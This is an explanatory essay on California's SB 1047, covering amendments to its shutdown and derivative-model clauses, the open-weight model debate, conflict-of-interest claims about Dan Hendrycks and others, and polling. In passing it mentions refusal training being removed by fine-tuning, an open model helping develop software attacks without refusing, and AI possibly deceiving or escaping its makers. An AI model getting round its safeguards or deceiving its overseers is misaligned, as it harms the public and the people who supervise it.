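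The brief fine-tune in Howard's example changed what Qwen would say, but the model had probably already learned the facts about Taiwan and Xinjiang during its original training. A developer that wants to publish weights could leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, then fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test whether it can help with a weapon. If it still can't, publishing the weights may well be reasonable. This approach gets harder as models become better at working out things that weren't in their training data.

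### What the amendments fixed

Defenders of open models worried most about two clauses. One required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the other defined when a modified model became someone else's responsibility. Legislators rewrote both several times.

| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down | When a fine-tuned model became someone else's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
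| Senate version, May 2024 | The model and its derivatives on any computer in "a person's" control | Never; only an independently trained model was exempt |
| 5 June | Copies controlled by the original developer or a computing cluster | After more than 25 percent of the original computation |
| Privacy committee, 18 June | Training, the covered model, and derivatives under the developer's control | After 3×10^25 operations |
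| Final version, August | Training, and only models and derivatives under the developer's control | After 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million |

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, read the early text as requiring a switch that would shut down every copy and derivative of a model. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* asked how that could work once a third party had downloaded the model, and urged legislators to limit developers' duties to what they controlled. Mowshowitz thought the bill had always limited duties in this way. But the wording encouraged the Alliance's reading, and even the 5 June clarification was hard to follow, as the California Chamber of Commerce complained.

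The privacy committee simplified the shutdown requirement. A developer could build the mechanism into the computers that ran the model rather than into the model itself. The committee assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The final text removed the remaining doubt by saying that the requirement covered even an unmodified model only if the developer controlled it. The June amendments limited incident reports in the same way, as Mowshowitz noted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, so Meta would not have had to report what other people did with their copies of its models.

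Wiener defended the result as a way to encourage developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he cited the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the phrase "controlled by the developer" as responses to the open-source community's concerns.

These changes settled the fear of a kill switch but not the fear of liability, and in one respect the committee's amendments made the developer's position worse. The earlier text had exempted derivative models from most of the bill. The committee noticed that a company could escape its duties by copying its own model to another machine and calling the copy a derivative, so it made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. A company that published weights was now clearly responsible for cheap modifications that strangers made to its model.

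Commentators often confused which of the bill's duties covered copies of a model run by other people. Accountable AI told readers that Meta would not be responsible for those copies, which was true of shutdowns and incident reports but not of the duty of care. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made the opposite mistake. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he cited the difficulty of making an "off switch" work on open models, although the final bill did not require developers to shut down other people's copies. He was more accurate in saying that the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but still left a significant burden.

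### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

On 8 August 2024, a week before Wiener announced his last major amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face sent him a joint letter. Mozilla makes the open-source Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a nonprofit that trains and studies open models, and Hugging Face hosts such models. They supported the goal of responsible AI and praised CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, but wanted changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024).

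They argued that the maker of a general-purpose open model could not reasonably be expected to control its users, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that no one will use it to write a ransom note. They particularly objected to having to name tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivative models, and they found the term "reasonable assurance" too open-ended. They also considered the bill's definition of open-source AI too narrow, because many developers publish weights under licences that forbid illegal or unsafe uses.

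The comparison with a word processor leaves out much of what the bill said. SB 1047 was about critical harms, and about models that provide help a person could not easily get elsewhere. A ransom note is not a critical harm, and the criminal could have written it by hand. But the comparison does capture the difficulty of controlling how a model is used after its weights are released. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and block a user, while one that publishes the weights has to do all its safety work beforehand.

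Wiener's August amendments dealt with the complaints about reasonable assurance and naming tests, and the final text contained no definition of open-source AI. It still held developers responsible for derivatives of their models, which was the main complaint for a company like Meta.

The three organisations also warned that startups, researchers and universities would soon pass the computing threshold. They wanted regulators to raise it as larger models proved harmless. But the bill also set a $100 million floor on training costs, which some supporters considered a loophole, and few university laboratories were likely to spend that much on one model.

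### Li and Bengio

Fei-Fei Li had made the best-known case for open models two days earlier. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that the bill would damage public institutions, universities and small technology companies, which were already far behind the largest companies. (Her own AI company gave her a possible interest in the outcome.)

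Fei-Fei Li's main objection was to the kill switch. She wrote that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete, and that students could not learn their trade without open models to study. By then the privacy committee had narrowed the kill switch clause to copies under the developer's control, so her fear was out of date, as Marcus pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to her. He added that the bill required developers to take only reasonable precautions against a few very serious misuses, whereas she had suggested that they would have to foresee all misuse.

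But Li also objected that the bill held the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, and Marcus did not say how that would work for a fine-tuned copy. If Meta's lawyers advised against publishing open models because of this liability, students who need those models would lose them, just as they would if Meta switched them off.

Bengio (2024), in *Yoshua Bengio*, a reply that Fortune published nine days after Li's article, came closer to addressing this problem. Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the reply. Bengio described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it "always good no matter the circumstances". He wrote that people were using an open model to generate child pornography on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could withdraw the model.

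That example proves his point about recall, but it is less useful as an argument for SB 1047, because the bill did not list such crimes, however terrible, among its critical harms. Bengio was mainly concerned about much more capable models. For those, he said, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise", and banning illegal activity in the terms of service would not be enough.

Bengio therefore conceded that the bill, though it might be a light burden for most developers, would have been a heavy one for anyone who wanted to publish the weights of a model far beyond those of 2024. Other supporters tended to play this down. Bengio accepted it because he thought the public should decide how much risk to take in exchange for the benefits of open models, and that otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone.

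### Which critics accepted catastrophic risk

Among the critics who focused on open models, few said whether they thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Li did not, and complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face endorsed responsible development in general terms. Howard expressly declined to judge the bill's goals and wrote only about whether it would achieve them. Lee accepted that no one should make large models freely available if they really threatened humanity, but he did not say that they did. Dean Ball, who did call the risks serious, had defended the legal waivers that protect open-source developers from liability.

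The dispute over open models was only partly among AI safety supporters, but some of the arguments were addressed to them. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by a free-market think tank and signed by organisations and individuals, claimed that open models had so far been essential to interpretability and safety research. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers by examining the numbers inside it, which they can't do through an ordinary chat window. The letter acknowledged that SB 1047 would not ban any existing open model, but called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

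Losing that research would matter to anyone worried about AI deceiving or escaping its makers, since it may be one of the better ways to detect the problem early. But existing open models and new ones below the thresholds would have stayed available, and researchers can learn much from smaller models. A developer could also let selected researchers examine a dangerous model without releasing its weights to everyone. The loss would have been greatest for research on behaviour that appears only in the largest models, particularly if companies refused access to researchers likely to embarrass them.

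The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* agreed that open models helped with certain kinds of research. But it compared the academics' position to that of scientists in other fields who sometimes decide that a line of research is too dangerous to pursue.

### Whether liability alone would have stopped Meta

Lee thought the derivative rules could "keep Meta's lawyers up at night". Meta could train Llama to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but probably could not stop someone from undoing that training. If one possible reading of a law could cost a company millions of dollars, a cautious lawyer would advise it to keep the weights private. The bill would then have discouraged open releases even if no court ever ruled against a developer.

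He was writing about the July text. The August amendments reduced the risk to Meta by limiting fines and making reasonable care the standard. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which gives the supporters' reading of the final bill, adds that judges would often ask whether the developer's actions were a "but-for cause" of the harm. Under that test, Meta would not be liable if a criminal could have caused the same disaster without its model.

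The bill's exception for publicly accessible information had a gap. A terrorist might have got dangerous instructions from a modified Llama that a rival's open model could also have provided. If the rival's model was also large enough to be covered, the exception would not have helped Meta, because it counted only sources other than covered models. Meta would have had to argue more generally that its model did not cause the harm. A court might well have accepted that defence, but Meta's lawyers could not have guaranteed that it would.

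Lee also asked whether a court would consider a model's benefits. Someone can make a truck into a bomb with fertiliser and diesel fuel, but it would be absurd to stop selling trucks for that reason. Likewise, an open model that helps with one cyberattack might help defenders prevent many more. Courts often weigh an activity's usefulness in ordinary negligence cases. SB 1047's list of factors for judging reasonable care covered the developer's safety work but not the model's benefits, though the list was not exclusive.

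Mowshowitz gave Lee the bluntest reply: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." The academics, more cautiously, expected liability to discourage open releases "in cases where the risks are real and unreasonable" and considered this a purpose of the bill. Companies would still decide alone whether to release a model, but would be held accountable if the release led to a disaster.

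This reply holds only if the company weighs the same benefits and harms that society does. With open models, most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose publishing a model would be worth $50 million to Meta and $2 billion to the startups, researchers and defenders who use it. If Meta expects to pay $80 million on average in liability, it will keep the weights private, even though the release would do far more good than harm. On the other hand, a company that can't pay for the worst disasters may publish a model that it should have kept private. Liability could therefore have prevented some worthwhile releases while allowing some that were too risky.

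Howard wanted to avoid the problem by regulating *deployment*, meaning the use of a model in a running system, but not the *release* of weights. He argued that weights are only a list of numbers and cause no harm until someone runs them. His rule would have suited open developers well, and it would work for a bank or a hospital that obeys the law, but it would do little about a terrorist who runs the model in private. The academics had asked of similar proposals what the "application" is when someone with no regard for the law uses a model to cause massive damage.

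### Open models since the veto

California has never made developers responsible for modified open models, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and SB 53 contains no such rule. Even so, Meta did not do what Lee had expected. It published two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but by its own figures both took less computing time to train than Llama 3.1 405B, so SB 1047 would probably not have covered them. That July, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Meta, the company that defenders of open weights most feared losing, has continued to publish some models, but it became more cautious without the law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, many people would surely have blamed the bill for that caution.

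Chinese companies now make the leading open models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The delay had grown slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

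These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis comparing public and private tests, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the real delay would be closer to eight months.

Among the critical harms, the best recent evidence is on cyberattacks. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure may not mean the gap has widened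 again.

Defenders need time to repair the weaknesses that new models can find. AISI warned that they have less time now that the gap between open-weight and frontier models has narrowed to a few months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Decoder also reports that open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

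AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it helped develop attacks on software without refusing. It was the best open model yet at this work but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Supporters can take these findings as confirmation that the safeguards on closed models protect the public for only a few months before someone publishes a model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards or none. Critics can reply that a California law would have kept Meta's models off the internet while criminals downloaded Chinese ones. The state would have struggled to enforce SB 1047 against a Beijing company that did no business in California. Some Chinese models might also have cost too little to train for the bill to cover them.

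### What evidence on marginal risk would settle

Much of the disagreement is about the marginal risk of each release. To measure that risk, researchers would have to compare what people achieve with the model to what they achieve with the best alternative, because a model's test score does not capture the difference.

To test the risk of biological weapons, researchers could give novices a difficult but harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. One group would use only the internet, another an older open model, and a third the new open model with its refusals removed. If the third group did no better than the others, the new release would add little danger of this kind, and a law that discouraged it would do more harm than good. If the third group did much better, defenders of the release would have to show benefits large enough to justify it.

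For cyberattacks, the comparison has to include defenders. Lee's claim that a model could make the internet more secure overall is testable in principle. Investigators could record which models attackers used in serious incidents, and whether defenders with access to the same models found and fixed the weaknesses sooner. For safety research, someone could count how many important findings required the weights of the largest open models, rather than smaller models or private access.

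Even good measurements would leave a problem that no single developer can solve. Suppose open models of a certain ability raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 3 in 10,000. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, a company that publishes today adds only four months of that risk, or 1 in 10,000. Each company can honestly say its own release made little difference, even though the releases together account for the whole increase. A court that considered only what one developer had added could therefore excuse all of them. A rule that stopped only the Californian companies would also leave most of the danger in place.

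## Whether the lead sponsor had a conflict of interest

Some opponents of SB 1047 worried about its effect on open models and also distrusted the people behind it. In July 2024 it emerged that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup with tools for testing AI models. The center's advocacy arm, the Action Fund, was co-sponsoring SB 1047, which would have required companies to test AI models. Whether this was a serious conflict of interest depends on how much influence Hendrycks and his colleagues had over the bill's text, and on whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan any business.

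### How the Action Fund came to co-sponsor the bill

In the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener said the issue of catastrophic risk came to him "organically" from startup founders and engineers in San Francisco. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said in May 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, that policymakers, including Wiener, had been sending the center many inquiries. American charities can do only limited lobbying, so the center set up the Action Fund partly to work on policy more directly. Calvin said Wiener published his intent bill, SB 294, and asked the three co-sponsors to help him flesh it out.

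Calvin later told Pirate Wires, a publication critical of the bill, that the center created the fund after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires then corrected its account to say that Wiener contacted the center, which created the fund, and that he invited the fund to co-sponsor only afterward. Perhaps he raised the idea with the center's staff and formally invited the fund once it existed. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, dates the fund to July 2023, two months before Wiener announced SB 294.

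Wiener made the approach in each version, which counts against the idea that Hendrycks sought a politician to create a market for him. But the center was probably in touch with Wiener before he published his outline. That outline already called for rigorous testing of the most advanced models and liability for foreseeable harm, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. So we can't assume he thought of the testing requirement without the center's help.

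Pirate Wires claimed that the Action Fund wrote SB 1047 "in all but name". Calvin said that the sponsors gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in. In August he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the sponsors had put "technical meat on the bones" and that Wiener was unusually involved in the details. Both accounts could be true, since a sponsor can draft much of a bill while the senator decides what to keep. The Action Fund therefore had real influence over the bill but did not control it.

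### The center's funding

Critics also pointed to the center's funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the center in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records another $1.43 million in February 2023, and Open Philanthropy recommended $4.03 million more that April. These grants total slightly more than the $10 million that Pirate Wires reported.

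A final grant of $1.87 million in October 2023 brought the total to about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy (2023) called it an "exit grant" that would cover roughly a year of the center's operations, so it was already ending its funding four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

The grants help explain how people worried about extinction could afford to work on policy full time, but they don't show that anyone expected to profit from the bill. Dean Ball made a broader claim about influence in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also given about $5 million to groups campaigning for more housing, including $500,000 to one that sponsored a Wiener housing bill. This suggests that Wiener and the grantmaker had friends in common before SB 1047, but their shared interest in housing is weak evidence about why he wrote a bill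 on AI.

### The charge against Hendrycks

Gorrell (2024) argued in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, published by Pirate Wires, that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. Gray Swan had just launched Shade, a product that could supply the test data developers would need for their SSPs and auditors. Hendrycks might therefore make money from a law that his own organisation had helped to draft. If Gray Swan's methods became the accepted standard, he might also gain power over how the whole industry judged safety. Gorrell added that the company already had a British government contract worth about £129,000, which put it close to regulators in another country that might pass a similar law.

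The timing made this look worse, because Hendrycks had testified for the bill to the Assembly's judiciary committee on 2 July, before Gray Swan had publicly announced itself. Legislators may have had no way of knowing about his stake unless he told them.

Hendrycks replied that the bill required "more PWC type audits", referring to the accounting firm PwC. An auditor would check whether a company had done what it said, not whether its testing was good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he, as an adviser, was not involved in any such work. Pirate Wires noted that Gray Swan's website called him a co-founder as well as an adviser, and argued that an auditor like PwC would still need data from a tool like Shade.

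On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it had no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that its business did not depend on the bill. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

Hendrycks announced the divestment six days after Gorrell's article, which Pirate Wires (2024) dates 19 July. Another copy is dated 19 June 2024, which would mean that he kept his shares for five weeks after the accusation. The July date must be right, because the article mentions his testimony on 2 July and Gray Swan's launch later that month.

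### Whether the bill would have helped Gray Swan

Hendrycks had the stronger argument on audits. The version of the bill then before the Assembly did not require them until 2028. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes the final text as calling the yearly check an "independent audit of compliance". Hendrycks's description was slightly oversimplified, because compliance included taking reasonable care, and an auditor could hardly judge that without looking at the quality of the tests. But Gray Swan could not easily have sold a developer its testing tools and then served as that developer's independent auditor, so it gave up little by promising to stay out of auditing.

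Its promise did not settle the wider question about testing tools, because developers would have had to test their models no matter who did the audit. A company that had neglected testing might have bought a product like Shade to catch up.

Calvin put the total cost of compliance at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. If six companies each trained a $150 million model in a year and spent 5 percent of that on compliance, they would spend $45 million in total. If a fifth of that went to outside testing tools, all the sellers of such tools would share $9 million. That is tiny compared with the cost of the models, but it would matter to a new startup. The number of companies and the shares are invented for illustration.

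Much of that spending might have happened without the bill. The leading companies had already pledged to test their models, and several had their own staff to do it. Gray Swan said it wanted to sell to developers of every size, most of whom the bill would not have covered. Its British contract, which Pirate Wires treated as a sign of influence, also shows that it could find customers without SB 1047.

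Hendrycks had a potential conflict of interest until he gave up his shares, and he should have made it public before he testified. It is much harder to argue that the conflict shaped the bill. He had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk through the center well before Gray Swan's launch, and a person with that view would want companies to test their models whether or not he sold the tools. The fund also kept backing SB 1047 after he announced his divestment. Three weeks after that announcement, Wiener brought the audits forward by two years, a change from which Hendrycks no longer stood to gain.

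Ball raised the matter again after the divestment, saying the episode showed how easily conflicts arise when one person works on research, policy and startups at once. He also argued that people who help write regulations are well placed to get jobs enforcing them. Selling shares does not address that concern, and the August amendments did reserve a place for an AI safety expert on the Board of Frontier Models. But experts on almost any subject have the same interest in laws that call for expertise, and a legislature that excluded them all would have to write technical laws without their advice.

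### The $20 million story

Some supporters overstated the divestment. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity to protect his lobbying from attack. After readers questioned this, Alexander added a correction saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million referred to shares Hendrycks said he had turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

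Hendrycks had advised xAI on safety since 2023. He told TIME that year that he took a salary of $1 and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that in November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, for $12 a year and no equity.

Refusing shares in xAI is good evidence that money was not his main motive, if his account of the offer is accurate. It does not rebut the charge about Gray Swan, where he did hold shares. His $1 salary did not make him independent of xAI either, since an adviser can be loyal to a company without owning any of it. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) pointed out his connection to xAI in June, so at least that connection was public during the debate. The Center for AI Safety has since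 appointed a former xAI leader, Devin Kim, as its president.

### The opponents' interests

Fei-Fei Li had a possible conflict of interest similar to Hendrycks's. According to Alexander, she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against the bill. He complained that neither her article in Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this.

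The test applied to Gray Swan gives a similar result for Li's company. SB 1047 would have placed duties on the company only if it trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds. The company might have suffered indirectly if other developers stopped publishing models it could use. Li therefore had a possible interest of uncertain size, but her public argument for open research also fits her career as an academic. Readers should have known about the interest, but it is no better proof of her motives than Shade was of Hendrycks's.

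Andreessen Horowitz had a more obvious interest, since it was publicly known to invest in AI. Venture capitalists profit when their startups grow, and many AI startups build on free models from companies such as Meta. Semafor reported that Andreessen Horowitz and other firms were lobbying Wiener over the developer's responsibility for modified models, the part of the bill most likely to affect those releases.

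Alexander also speculated about Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who opposed the bill. He noted that her investments were weighted towards AI, but admitted that the "boring explanation" was that she represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors in technology. He was similarly unsure about Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom, who had AI holdings but no more than many other people.

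Alexander's own evidence weakens the suspicion about Pelosi's shares. If the veto barely moved large AI companies' share prices, as he had argued, a shareholder had little to gain by stopping the bill. Her holdings could still explain her opposition, but only if she misjudged the effect on those prices.

### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic had far more at stake than Gray Swan, and it had business reasons both to oppose and to support SB 1047. The bill would have cost it money and exposed it to lawsuits. Several of the changes it requested, such as slower incident reports and narrower whistleblower protection, would have made compliance easier for it. But Anthropic already had a safety plan, so a law that required one might have been more expensive for less careful competitors. It also sold access to closed models and could have gained if Meta published fewer free ones.

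Calvin thought companies that ask for regulation often mean "mandate for the rest of the industry what I am doing now", without anyone checking that they comply. He did not accuse Anthropic of this and credited it with taking the risks seriously, but he said it still had the incentives of a large company. SB 53 is close to what he described, because it requires companies to follow plans they write themselves but does not require audits. However, Anthropic's main rivals already published safety policies, so the law gave it only a small advantage over them.

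The table compares the main interests in SB 1047.

| | Position | Financial interest | Possible effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | For | Gray Swan shares, until he gave them up | More demand for testing tools |
| Li | Against | Her AI startup | Fewer open models to build on |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Shares in AI startups | Fewer open models for those startups |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta | Against | Their own models | Compliance costs and liability; for Meta, riskier open releases |
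| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Its own models | Compliance costs and liability, but also for less careful rivals |
| xAI | For | Its own models | The same as for Anthropic |

Self-interest predicts the positions of the three large opponents fairly well. It predicts those of Anthropic and xAI less well, since they supported the bill even though they would have had to obey the same rules. They may have done so because they expected it to hurt their competitors more, or because they believed what they said about the danger.

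Anthropic has since given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. (This is separate from the $20 million in the story about Hendrycks.) The group had raised over $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied up to a quarter of it. The donation could be a costly sign of sincerity or an investment in rules that suit the company.

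### What disclosure can settle

If Hendrycks had declared his shares before testifying in July, legislators could have asked him what Gray Swan planned to sell. A disclosure line under Li's article would have let readers decide how far to rely on her as a neutral academic. Disclosure also makes a remedy possible, as when Hendrycks gave up his stake within a week of the article that revealed it.

Disclosure rules leave large gaps. Axios had to rely on an unnamed source to report that Anthropic had given Public First Action nothing more since its first donation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* explains that groups with Public First Action's legal status can keep their donors private even when they pass money to political committees that must name theirs. The Action Fund has the same status. Its revenue in 2023 was $718,870, but that figure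 doesn't identify who gave the money.

Even a full list of payments could not show what someone would have believed without them. According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his OpenAI equity so that he could speak freely about the company, which is about as clear a sign of sincerity as a critic can offer. Yet *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that senior figures in government and at OpenAI were still alleging in 2025 that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of hidden billionaires.

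A person's sincerity also doesn't make their argument correct. Li's warning about the kill switch was out of date regardless of who had invested in her company, but her objection to liability for other people's misuse was serious. Hendrycks could have been right about the need for testing and still have made money from it.

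## How strong the supporters' coalition was

By September 2024, SB 1047 had the support of most state legislators, several large unions, more than a hundred people in the entertainment business and, according to most polls, a majority of voters, although some critics described it as the project of a small, well-funded group. Its supporters failed to persuade Newsom to sign it.

### What the polls asked

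Polls taken between May and September 2024 put support for SB 1047 at 28 to 80 percent. Much of the difference came from how pollsters described the bill.

The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned a statewide poll in May, as Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect. Interviewers for the poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), told voters that the proposal would require companies to test their most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" to any that could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid. The description included no argument against the proposal, and 77 percent supported it.

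In September YouGov put almost the same description to registered voters across the country. This poll was also paid for by a co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, which said in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that the results echoed those from May. The results were similar, but that is to be expected of two polls with nearly the same one-sided wording.

The 80 percent came from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, which had no "not sure" option. On the first question, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed it and 10 percent were unsure, according to Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Support was 2 points higher on the second question and opposition was 8 points higher, so undecided voters may have leaned against the bill.

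The California Chamber of Commerce publicised a very different result, from a poll described in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). Voters first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and might drive companies away. Only 28 percent supported the bill, while 46 percent opposed it.

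The Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill capped fines so that a company would have had to spend $200 million on computing power to face a first fine of $20 million, and few small startups could spend that much.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for regulation, but its questions were more balanced. In its July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), respondents read arguments from both sides, including the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", and 59 percent supported the bill while 20 percent opposed it. When critics complained about the wording, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. Their question mentioned the new state board and the Attorney General's power to sue, then gave each side's main argument. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose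 it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent were for the bill and 25 percent against.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Arguments in the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsor's state poll, May | 800 likely California voters | For only | 77% | Not given |
| AIPI's first poll, July | 1,000 Californians | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Poll publicised by the Chamber, August | 1,005 likely California voters | Against only | 28% | 46% |
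| Co-sponsor's national poll, September | 1,136 registered US voters | For only | 78% | 12% |
| Jointly worded poll, September | 1,018 likely California voters | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The jointly worded poll is the best estimate, because an opponent helped write it. Its result is close to AIPI's July result, which suggests that AIPI's wording did not distort the answers much.

### What support for an unfamiliar bill can predict

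The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15 as Colson and Ball asked voters further questions. After voters had considered a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. The next question named people and groups on each side, such as Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, and supporters then led 48 to 33.

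These were different questions, so the fall does not measure how many people changed their minds. In a real campaign, voters would have heard both the arguments and the names, so the bill would probably have kept a lead, though a smaller one than 62 to 25. Pelosi's opposition may have mattered most to her own party. Among Democrats, 68 percent supported the bill on the first question, but 50 percent sided with its supporters after seeing the names. Among Republicans, the figure fell only from 53 to 47 percent.

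The July poll also showed that many people cared little about the bill. Although 59 percent supported it, only 47 percent thought their representatives should vote for it, and 38 percent were unsure. Forty-seven percent said a state representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their own vote, 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for the representative, and 16 percent said less likely.

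A legislator could reasonably conclude from this that voting for SB 1047 was politically safe, but it did not show that a veto would hurt Newsom. People often say that an issue they have just read about will affect their vote, then forget it by election day. Newsom was also in his last term as governor, so he would not face reelection to that office.

Polls are even less useful on the bill's details. In early August, AIPI polled Californians on several changes Anthropic had requested. In AIPI's *Poll*, 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 percent preferred what AIPI presented as Anthropic's framework, holding companies liable only after a catastrophe. But Anthropic had also accepted some enforcement before harm, so the option most respondents rejected was simpler than its actual proposal.

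Colson went too far in calling the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the stronger bill. People who first hear of the Frontier Model Division in a survey can say whether such an agency sounds sensible, but they can't judge whether it would write good guidance. In July, 34 percent had been unsure about the agency.

The polls conflict less than they seem to on whether California should act at all. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent said the federal government was the best place for AI policy and 25 percent said the states. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to Washington. A voter could prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did not act, as Wiener did.

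Support for rules on catastrophic risk seems to have lasted. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that most voters in Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's California district opposed his efforts to weaken such protections. The group campaigns against those efforts, so its poll deserves the same caution as the co-sponsors' polls.

### Who joined the coalition, and why

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on 26 August, two days before the Assembly vote. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, called the timing critical. Musk had warned about AI for at least a decade, and he was not on good terms with Wiener, whom he had publicly insulted the month before. So he probably shared the concern about catastrophe, whatever xAI stood to gain or lose.

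Musk's support made it harder to call the bill an attack on technology. It was less obviously useful with Newsom, a Democrat, since Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July.

SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters and other performers, had more specific worries about AI. Scott Alexander thought the union's letter to Newsom made it sound ready to back almost any law against AI because its members feared for their voices and jobs. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball wrote that the co-sponsor Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members who, in his view, simply disliked AI. He said they knew little about catastrophic risk and that some dismissed it.

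More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others signed a letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They wrote that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction. They thanked Newsom for signing bills to protect artists, but said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone". The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* called the endorsements the first organised celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

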